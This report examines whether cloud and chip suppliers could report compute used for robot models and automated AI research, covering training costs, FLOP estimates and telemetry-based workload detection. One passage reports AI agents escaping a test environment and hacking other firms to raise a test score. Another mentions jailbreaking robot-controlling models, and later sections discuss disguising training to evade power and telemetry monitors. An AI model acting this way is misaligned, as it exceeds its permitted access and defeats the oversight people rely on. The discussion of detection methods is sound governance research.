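# Reporting by cloud providers and chip makers on computing used for robotic and self-improving AI

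## What does it mean for compute providers to report on robotic and self-improving AI?

Compute reporting means that a company supplying large-scale computing tells a public body who uses its chips, how much they use, and for what kind of work, either because it must or because it has promised to. Compute is the computing power that AI systems need, both during development and afterwards. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it out, and chip makers, above all NVIDIA, sell the hardware. Both count as compute providers. Governments already use private firms in this way. Banks keep records and check identities to stop money laundering, and airlines verify who boards. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers could play a similar role for AI.

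Their argument concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the largest and most capable models of the day. But the same chips are also used to train robots that act on their own and to run AI systems that help make better AI. Whether reporting could cover those uses depends on what records they leave and who holds those records.

Training is the computation that produces or changes an AI model. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question or move a mechanical arm. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. AI chips, also called accelerators, are specialised processors for training and inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" only for high-end chips in data centres. That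 definition is too narrow for robots, because a robot often carries an AI chip of its own.

### One robot model, from recording to factory floor

*GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a model for humanoid robots, contains enough figures to follow most of the path. GR00T N1 is a robot foundation model, which is a large model that learns from video, language and movement data and can then control different robots in many tasks. It takes in camera images, a written instruction and the current position of the robot's joints, and outputs movement.

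The work began with people wearing wrist trackers and gloves that followed each finger. Their movements steered a humanoid robot while a camera on its head recorded the scene. This method, called teleoperation, is slow. NVIDIA recorded 88 hours itself and added public recordings of other robots and first-person video of people cooking or assembling things. Datasets of this kind have since grown a great deal. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives about 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of teleoperation for GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026. Still, recording takes little computing. A cloud company that stored the files would have a record of a customer with a lot of video, and its record of a film archive would look similar.

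Eighty-eight hours of recordings was far too little, so NVIDIA adapted existing video generators to them and produced 827 hours of new clips, in which the robot carries out instructions it was never given. Each second of video took two minutes to generate on an L40, a data-centre chip. The whole batch took about 105,000 chip-hours, spread over 3,600 chips. The main training run took roughly 50,000 chip-hours, though on the much faster H100. A provider's records for this robot would therefore have shown more chip-hours for generating video than for the main training run.

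NVIDIA used up to 1,024 H100s at once for training. If all of them had been in use throughout, the run would have lasted about two days. An H100 performs at most around 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the run cannot have used much more than 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

NVIDIA makes the chips as well as the model, but other robot developers rent computing. According to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026), the cloud company Nscale signed a multi-year deal in September 2026 to supply computing for the models and robots of Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Nscale would hold the contract, the customer's name, the number and type of chips, the hours and the invoices, while the chip maker's sales ledger would ordinarily show only its direct buyer. But Nscale is also taking a stake in Figure, and NVIDIA has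 invested in both companies, according to Dina's *Nscale Figure deal* (2026). Both suppliers therefore have reason to know a good deal about Figure beyond what data-centre metering would show.

Developers next refine a trained model's core skills in simulation, before they risk a real machine. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes NVIDIA tools that train thousands of simulated robots in parallel on tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Simulation also produces more training data. For GR00T N1, developers used simulation to turn a small set of human demonstrations into 780,000 simulated ones in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

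The records from this step depend on how the customer buys computing. According to The Robot Report, RoboForce, which builds robots for solar farms and construction sites, uses the cloud company Nebius, and its engineers can start data generation, simulation and training from a single configuration file. Nebius can bill for all of that without separating the stages. CoreWeave, another cloud company, markets a "physical AI" service that includes ready-made robot simulators and CoreWeave engineers embedded in the customer's team. When a customer chooses one of those simulators, CoreWeave learns what the work is.

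The developer then copies the finished model to a chip inside the robot. In *What Is NVIDIA's Three-Computer Solution for Robotics?*, Huang (2024) lists NVIDIA's product for each stage: DGX machines for training, RTX PRO servers for simulation, and a small computer called Jetson Thor for the robot. Jetson Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts. It runs the model only metres or centimetres from the motors because the robot must react quickly, for example when it is about to drop something.

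The cloud company's record may stop at this point, with a file transfer as the last entry. NVIDIA or its distributor has a record of who bought the Jetson module and in what quantity, but it may not know more. When NVIDIA (2026) announced a humanoid design for university laboratories, it said that researchers keep control of their robot data, telemetry and logs.

An exception is a robot steered from a data centre by a general-purpose model. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 percent on a benchmark of robot tasks, but took 18.56 seconds for a single inference. A robot that worked this way would be very slow, but it would keep generating inference records for as long as it ran.

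Most robots need their model adapted after they leave the laboratory, usually because the buyer has a different arm or a different job for it. NVIDIA (2026) released a later version, GR00T N1.7, with an example command that adapts the model to a new robot on one chip. With GR00T 2, five demonstrations per new task, totaling less than three minutes of data, raised average success across 50 tasks from 40 to 95 percent. A cloud provider would have a small invoice among millions if the buyer rented the chip, and no record of the work if the buyer used their own.

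Robots also produce data while in use. Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, describes Walden Robotics, whose factory robots keep learning after installation and ask for help when they need it. A developer can send this data back to the data centre, retrain the model there and distribute the new version. Retraining leaves the same kinds of records as the original training, usually on a smaller scale. Alternatively, the robot can adapt on site.

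### Two meanings of "self-improving"

A robot that adapts on the spot is self-improving in one sense. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, uses the term online adaptation for adjustments that a robot makes in real time, including learning new skills and responding to unforeseen conditions. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a method that adapts a robot's behavior without changing any of the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The model receives a history of earlier attempts as part of its input, with a score for each, and uses it to choose the next movement. Task success rose in simulation and on real robots, including on some tasks that were new to the model. Because the method involves no training, its use would count as zero under a rule based on training FLOP.

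In AI policy, "self-improving" usually refers to AI that does a substantial part of the work of making better AI. Such a system might propose a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiment and judge the result. This is also called automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement when each improved system takes over the work of improving the next. The outcome is a new and more capable model, whereas a self-improving robot only gets better at its job.

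The two also differ in where the computing happens. AI research needs data centres for the AI systems that do the research, their experiments and the training runs that follow. A provider (or the developer, if it owns the data centre) will therefore have plenty of records, but they may resemble the records of any other AI development. The robot that learns on the factory floor may leave no record outside the factory.

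Some work involves both robotic and self-improving AI. Docca mentions MicroAGI, a company that adapts GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables and uses automated agents to build and calibrate the simulations in which the robot practises. The agents do work that an engineer would otherwise do to train another AI, in order to make a robot better at one small task. A reporting rule would have to specify whether such work counts.

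### Why compute became a point of oversight

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and send across borders, but chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that consume a great deal of power. Compute is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it, and quantifiable, since anyone with access to the hardware can count chips and hours. A handful of firms also dominate several steps of the supply chain, so a government has few companies to deal with.

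These properties came to matter because AI developers began using far more compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) estimates that the compute used for leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Frontier developers could no longer work without their suppliers noticing. Governments also have reason to ask suppliers because they otherwise depend largely on what AI companies disclose about themselves, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that these companies have growing incentives to obscure that information.

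Some of this carries over to robots. A $3.5 billion contract is large enough to detect. Robotics also has few suppliers. Huang lists 1X, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and XPENG among the humanoid makers adopting NVIDIA's robotics platform, though a supplier's list of its own customers is also advertising. The chip inside a robot is harder to track. A government can have its sale recorded or blocked, but once installed, the chip uses about as much power as an incandescent light bulb, too little to find through electricity use.

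Advocates of compute oversight concede that AI can be highly capable or dangerous without using much compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from oversight, but they name specialised military AI as a case where a small amount of compute could pose a major risk and governments would need other tools. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human and took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. GR00T N1's training compute was in a similar range. Robot models may well come to need more, and the Figure contract suggests that at least one developer expects to need far more.

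### Who, how much, what for

A report from a compute provider could contain three pieces of information, each harder to obtain than the one before.

A provider learns the customer's name with almost no extra effort, because it has to bill someone. But that name may belong to a subsidiary or a reseller, and finding out who is behind it requires a know-your-customer check like those banks carry out.

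The billing system also records how much computing the customer used, as chips multiplied by hours. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires an estimate of how busy the chips were and a decision about which computing to count together. The total for GR00T N1, for example, is very different depending on whether it includes the computing used to generate video. If a developer bought the computing for the video from one cloud company and the computing for training from another, neither company would have the full figure.

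Providers will find it hardest to report what the computing was for. Heim, Fist and colleagues think providers can probably learn to tell large-scale training from inference using the technical data they already hold, but say that providers cannot at present verify finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. This is a serious obstacle to reporting on robotic AI, because the type of data is a large part of what distinguishes training for robots from other training. The provider must therefore rely on what the customer chooses to tell it. Customers can share quite a lot, as CoreWeave's embedded engineers and Nscale's shareholding show, but relying on them works best when they make only robots and are happy to be known for it.

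No known rule in force requires compute providers to report robotics use as such, and no published proposal appears to include such a requirement. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, based reporting on the size of a training run and whether a cloud customer was foreign, and related proposals focus on frontier models whatever their purpose. Under rules like the order's, a provider would report a robot developer only if the developer was foreign or its model was very large. AI that does AI research has received more attention than robotics, and several proposals address it by name.

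## Why single out robots and self-improving AI?

The most obvious reason for a reporting rule to single out robots is that they can injure people. With self-improving AI, the concern is that research done by machines could move faster than anyone can check it. Together, the two could also let industry grow without human workers, if robots built robots, chips and power plants.

### Robots that can hurt people

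In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that robots should be treated as a separate policy problem. Some of the harms they describe come from deliberate misuse. Many robots now take orders through a language model, and researchers have "jailbroken" such models, meaning they wrote prompts that get around the safety rules. The technique works on robot dogs and driving assistants that anyone can buy. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could use it to make a machine set off explosives or run into people.

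Other harm would be accidental. Developers train robots largely in simulation, which never quite matches the real world. A humanoid might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide off. Perlo and colleagues also cite reports of more industrial injuries after factories introduced AI-controlled robots.

Robots can also watch people. A security camera covers one spot, but a robot carries its cameras and microphones through homes and streets, and someone in a government or company with access to the recordings could follow a person around the clock. Perlo and colleagues mostly leave military uses aside, but they note that manufacturers already build AI-controlled drones to kill, and that fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat when they wrote.

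Danger justifies a reporting duty for cloud companies only if AI also makes robots harder for ordinary safety inspectors to deal with and compute providers can see something the inspectors miss. The first condition has good support. Engineers used to program every motion of an industrial arm in advance, so an inspector could check the motions. The EU's Machinery Regulation still forbids a machine from acting beyond "its defined task and movement space", but that space is hard to define for a robot that attempts whatever its owner asks.

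The second point has much less support. Perlo and colleagues recommend safety research, certification before robots reach the public, industry standards and clearer liability, all of which apply to the robot or the company that sells it. A regulator who wants to know how a robot learned can ask its maker. AV STEP, a proposed US programme for self-driving vehicles, would have manufacturers disclose what kinds of simulation they used in training. A jailbreak happens after the sale, so the training records would not show it.

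Dangerous drones may be hard to find through the computing they use. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, describes how the war in Ukraine pushed production of small camera-guided drones above two million a year. Much of that production began in artisan workshops. Pilots steer these drones by watching video from the onboard camera, and the software to replace the pilots may well be the kind of small, specialised military AI that Sastry and colleagues concede compute oversight would miss.

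A cloud provider's records could still matter when there is no product to inspect, for instance while a contractor secretly trains a military robot. But an army that wanted secrecy would probably use its own data centre.

### What robots do in 2026

The harm robots could do now depends on how many there are and how much they can do without help. The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026 that five million industrial robots were at work in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. Denain and Rivière estimate production of other types of robots as well, and how quickly it has been doubling since 2022.

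| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese manufacturers. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report more than 40,000 from another Chinese industry body, about twice the lowest estimate. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) cites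 Counterpoint's estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, with robots for parks, shops and other public places accounting for most of the growth.

Few of these machines do factory work. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year. Over 60 percent of the humanoids went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and about 19 percent guided visitors or served customers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together roughly 4,000 robots worldwide. Some of those work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, including groups of robots from AgiBot, the largest maker. Others, including many from the Chinese company Leju, produce data in training centres for future robots.

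Shipment figures do not measure how often a person has to step in. Denain and Rivière judged in April 2026 that most humanoids could not do much useful work, and that buyers wanted them mainly for research or marketing. The software has improved since then. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 reached 95 percent average success after a few demonstrations per task, but a robot that repeats a task every minute and fails one time in twenty needs help three times an hour. That may be acceptable in a factory with staff nearby, but it would not work in a factory without staff, which the industrial argument below requires.

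### AI research that outruns its overseers

Many more people began to support monitoring self-improving AI in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused its model training in response.

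A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on.

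The signatories know the technology well, but the letter is short and offers little evidence. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, identified three separate claims in the letter.

The first is that AI companies are close to fully automating their research. IFP thinks this has empirical support, since models are quickly getting better at programming and at choosing which experiments to run. It is less sure that the automation so far has sped up AI progress overall, because Anthropic's measurements suggested that it had, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup as of August.

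The second claim is that automation would bring serious risks. IFP calls these hard to evaluate but plausible, and describes two ways they could arise. Faster research could bring forward dangers such as help with biological weapons, leaving defenders less time to prepare. Automation could also leave fewer people checking the work. If AI systems improved faster than a company's monitoring, incidents like the one in July could become more frequent and more harmful. IFP adds that a company whose private models were far ahead of everyone else's could gain a great deal of power.

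The third claim is that governments should be able to pace the research. IFP considers "pace" too vague to judge. Its own version would set risk thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would have reason to move staff and chips from automated research to safety work, or to putting existing AI to use. AI could still advance much faster under this version than it does today.

Sceptics can reply that automated research may not speed up progress. New ideas could become harder to find, so that a fully automated laboratory only kept up the old pace. IFP accepts this possibility, and also that progress could stall for lack of data or because skill at problems with checkable answers does not carry over to messier work. This is a serious objection to forecasts of sudden leaps, but a weaker one to concerns about oversight, because a laboratory that hands its research to AI has fewer people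 reading the code and the results even if progress does not speed up.

### Robots that build robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do at a competitive price. Binder also assumes no further inventions.

Binder argues that such an AI could operate robots, since many desk jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Machines can already do skilled physical work under competent control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to perform surgery. Robots would also be cheap. If a robot can do the job, costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock. A robot half as productive would still pay for itself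 in twelve weeks.

The supply of workers limits growth today. A country that built far more factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Once factories can produce their own workers, it makes sense to put far more of the output into new factories.

Binder estimated the speed from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from data on the machinery and buildings each industry holds. If every industry grows at the same rate, their combined output has to supply the materials they use up, replace worn-out equipment, and add enough new equipment for the next round of growth. The fastest they can all grow is the highest rate at which every industry still gets what it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann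 worked out how to calculate this rate.

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Doubling still takes well under two years with construction delays included, and 20 months if people keep half the output for themselves. Growth would be slower at the start. From today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the next. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, considers a longer sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. It discusses doubling times as short as a week. Binder's estimate is easier to check because it relies on existing production methods rather than atomic manufacturing.

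Binder argues that warning of this matters because of how it could affect power. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. A government that no longer needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers could also safely ignore them.

A common objection is that a shortage of materials would limit growth. Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even much costlier minerals would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

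Reliability is a harder problem. Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate, but points out that if people had to do only one task in twenty, the existing workforce could support twenty times the production. This argument works if the tasks can be separated, but less well if every robot occasionally needs a person's help at unpredictable times, as many robots do today.

Hardware also takes time to make. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Robots need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about three million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs six, so there are only enough for some 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry buys any. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027,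 Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years. Much of the gap arises because Denain and Rivière assume human engineers and workers throughout and deliberately leave out robots that build robots. Their figures are a good guide to the first few years but do not rule out what Binder expects later.

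### Who would have to tell the government?

Even if all three arguments are right, the information does not have to come from a compute provider. Governments could see an industrial explosion in ordinary trade and industry statistics, as orders for machine tools and reducers jumped, companies built factories, and electricity use climbed. But the trigger, in Binder's argument, is AI that can do people's mental work, which companies develop in data centres. The industrial argument for watching compute therefore depends largely on the argument about AI research.

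For self-improving AI, the obvious source of information is the AI company. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between kinds of work, and how much goes to experiments that an AI designed. IFP would keep these disclosures voluntary but have Congress require others, such as those on risk management and incidents. Existing rules require little disclosure. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-ins.

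A provider's records could be used to check a developer's account, since they do not depend on the developer's honesty. Within one country this is useful but hardly essential, because the government can question the developer directly and, as IFP says, threaten it with legal action.

That threat is mostly empty between countries, and the case for involving providers is much stronger. If the United States and China agreed to limit automated AI research, each would want to know that the other had declared all its large data centres. Records of chip sales would help, and IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, track where American chips go. Each side would also want some assurance about how the declared chips were being used. IFP describes meters that would infer the type of work from signals such as power draw, but the technology is immature,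 and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on this kind of verification.

Chip makers could help with the simpler task of counting robots. Estimates of humanoid shipments differ by a factor of two, and a company that sells the computers inside robots knows how many it has sold. Its sales figures could narrow that range, but they would leave out robots with another maker's chip and may not show whether a module was for a humanoid or a forklift.

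## What can a cloud provider or chip maker see of its customers' work?

A cloud provider keeps several kinds of records on each customer, and those it collects most routinely contain the least information about what the work is for. Heim and colleagues catalogued these records to find out whether providers could secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify customers' claims and enforce rules. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

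### From the invoice to the code

The least intrusive records are like those an online shop keeps, and include the customer's name, billing address, payment details, and login times and internet addresses. A customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues think providers could still identify their largest customers, because so few companies rent enough chips to train a leading model that a provider can look closely at each one. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a risky client.

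A customer can hardly falsify the type of chip, the number of chips or the hours of use, because the provider assigns the machines and charges for them. This information also gives a first clue about the work. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips with fast links between them may well be training a large model, although a company running a popular chatbot can need as many.

Network traffic is more informative. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster (a group of linked machines), and they can measure how much each machine sends, where and when. Machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. In a large training run, the chips swap results in regular patterns but exchange little data with the internet, while a chatbot receives questions and sends answers over the internet all day. A provider can see this difference without reading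 the data.

Providers also monitor power draw, mainly to find faults and keep the machines running. Some read counters on the chips that measure how busy the processor and its memory are. This usually requires the provider's own software on the machine. A customer who rents the bare machine may not allow that software, but the provider can still measure electricity use and network traffic from outside.

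The most intrusive step would be to inspect a customer's code, training data and training settings. Providers design their services so that they do not normally do this. Their terms generally allow access only if the customer agrees, if the provider needs it to keep the cluster working, or if the law requires it. Customers can encrypt their files in storage and on the way to the data centre, but an ordinary chip has to work on unencrypted data, so a provider that controls the machine could in principle read the data during processing.

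Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, support confidential computing, which can keep a customer's code and data in a protected area that the cloud provider's software cannot read. The customer waits for the chip to send a digitally signed statement that it is genuine and in protected mode before releasing the key that decrypts the code and data inside this area. The provider still knows how many chips the customer is using, for how long, and how much electricity they draw.

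A customer could also use this hardware to prove a single fact, such as which dataset it used for training, while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues call this detailed workload verification. It would be very useful for reporting a model's purpose, but when they wrote, nobody had fully tested it in commercial use.

### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

Reporting rules often depend on a total number of FLOP, which does not appear on an invoice. A provider can estimate it:

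total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the customer's program achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the program achieves 40 percent of that:

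1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The provider knows exactly how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can look up their peak speed, but utilisation is uncertain. Well-tuned training usually reaches 35 to 50 percent, while a badly tuned program may reach only 10 or 20 percent.

| Utilisation | Total for 1,000 H100s over 30 days |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
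| 20 percent | 5.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| 40 percent | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 50 percent | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 100 percent (impossible in practice) | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

The same invoice is therefore consistent with totals that differ by a factor of five. A chip's peak speed also depends on how precisely the program stores its numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the provider may not know which the customer uses.

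Chip counters can narrow the range, but they are easy to misread. The "GPU utilization" counter in NVIDIA's software measures how much of the time a GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) was doing anything at all, so it can read 100 percent while the chip works at a third of its peak speed. Counters for the number of instructions executed give a better estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips with built-in meters for this purpose.

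Even specialists can arrive at quite different totals. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilisation, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. If each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the formula gives 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for that cluster, and about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold.

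This uncertainty matters most for customers close to a threshold. For everyone else, a provider can calculate the most computing they could have done by assuming 100 percent utilisation. The provider can establish from billing data alone that the customer with 1,000 H100s could not have come near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a month.

The total covers everything the customer did with the chips, so a customer could reach the same total with one large training run, twenty small ones or a chatbot.

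### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring from outside signals what kind of computation a customer is running. It works because training involves steps that inference does not. Both start with a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and updates the parameters. Training therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text.

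Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used data that a cloud provider could realistically collect. They ran 162 different jobs a total of 1,404 times on nine types of NVIDIA chip, ranging from a laptop model to the B200, a data-centre chip. They read nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They then trained a classifier to detect whether a chip was training a model from 30 seconds of readings, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It also worked on types of chip that were not in its training data, provided that the data covered a variety of other types.

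About 3 percent of the readings from other kinds of work set off a false alarm. Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, because a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A provider could reduce this risk by waiting for repeated alarms and then asking the customer for an explanation.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training as something else. The classifier still recognised most of the disguises, including ones missing from its training examples. It did worst against those they designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked, catching between 43 and 87 percent of them.

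This method depends on readings that have not been falsified. A cloud customer usually cannot alter what the provider measures, but a company that runs its own data centre could send an inspector false numbers, so an inspector who distrusts the company needs a separate sensor.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped such a sensor around the power cables of a single H200. They measured the current ten million times a second, in five-second recordings, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. From these recordings, a classifier could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not among its examples. Training stood out mainly because power dipped when the chip updated the parameters. Accuracy barely fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept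 only one reading in 256, so the sensor could be much slower.

The test conditions were favourable. The chip ran one job at a time in a continuous loop, and every recording of training contained at least one complete update, whereas a five-second sample taken in practice might fall between two updates.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suspected that a government could easily evade many methods of this kind if it accepted somewhat slower training, for example by 20 percent. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training more than that, by 28 to 69 percent, and their best detector still caught each one at least 98 percent of the time. These results are encouraging, but they cover only four disguises, and a government would have time to look for better ones.

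A provider can also check a chip's power use against the work the customer has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector that learns the power pattern of the declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. It was tested on one H200 that was supposed to be running a small language model or sitting idle. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

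The detector also needs a reliable recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the alarm stayed on for almost all of the chip's idle time, so the mistake was obvious. Another faulty recording was more dangerous because the detector missed every episode of hidden training and raised no alarm during the permitted work, so an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Kimpson could expose this fault by running some training openly and checking for an alarm, but this test does not catch every kind of faulty recording.

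A sensor on every chip would be expensive, and one power meter for a whole data centre would be much simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. Using five minutes of data at only two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

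However, all of their data came from a simulation, because companies do not publish such measurements for real data centres. In the simulation, one job used 90 percent of the power that went to AI work. This is realistic for a developer's own data centre during a big training run, but less so for a cloud shared by hundreds of customers. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other work with a regular rhythm can trigger the method, possibly including inference on large batches of data.

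None of the tests on real hardware used more than eight chips at once, whereas a leading model may need tens of thousands. Large runs may be easier to recognise, since the chips have to coordinate. Rahman and Tajdari detected over 99 percent of disguised training when it was spread across several chips. Cloud companies are better placed than outside researchers to test this. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published studies of the jobs in their own data centres, done for business reasons.

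*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that classifiers can tell training from inference only as long as the two leave different patterns, and that the two are becoming more alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem and then learns from the successful ones. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which are inference, even though their purpose is to train the model.

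### Can a provider tell what the model is for?

None of these experiments tried to identify the subject of the work, for example whether a new model would write text or control a machine. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier put speech recognition and image generation in the same group as chatbots, because all three are inference.

Other research has come closer. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that could tell ten model architectures apart with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. A model's architecture, or basic design, can hint at its subject, but developers use the same design for many purposes. The jobs on the MIT cluster were also probably more uniform than those of commercial customers. Rahman and Tajdari mention WAVE, a system that can distinguish families of inference work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE needs such detailed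 counters that jobs take at least 13 times as long, a delay that paying customers would be unlikely to accept.

Physical signals can reveal much more than the type of computation. Gargiulo and Kulp refer to research in which attackers worked out a model's design and parameters from a chip's emissions, and to other research that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model were active. A provider may therefore be able to find out the subject of a customer's work from outside. But using these techniques would amount to reading the customer's confidential data, which the provider's contracts are meant to prevent.

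The simplest alternative is to ask customers what they intend to do. Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare this and that providers compare the declaration with their technical data. The comparison could expose a customer who promised to run a finished model and instead trained a new one, but it would not expose one who admitted to training a model and lied about its purpose.

### What chip makers know

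A chip maker knows most about its customers at the time of sale, when it has the buyer's name, the type and number of chips, the price and the delivery address. If the buyer is a server manufacturer or a reseller, its contract with the chip maker determines how much the chip maker learns about the next owner. A chip maker may also find out who has a chip when someone asks for technical help or a warranty repair. A customer with a difficult problem might explain the work in detail, but a smuggler is unlikely to ask for help.

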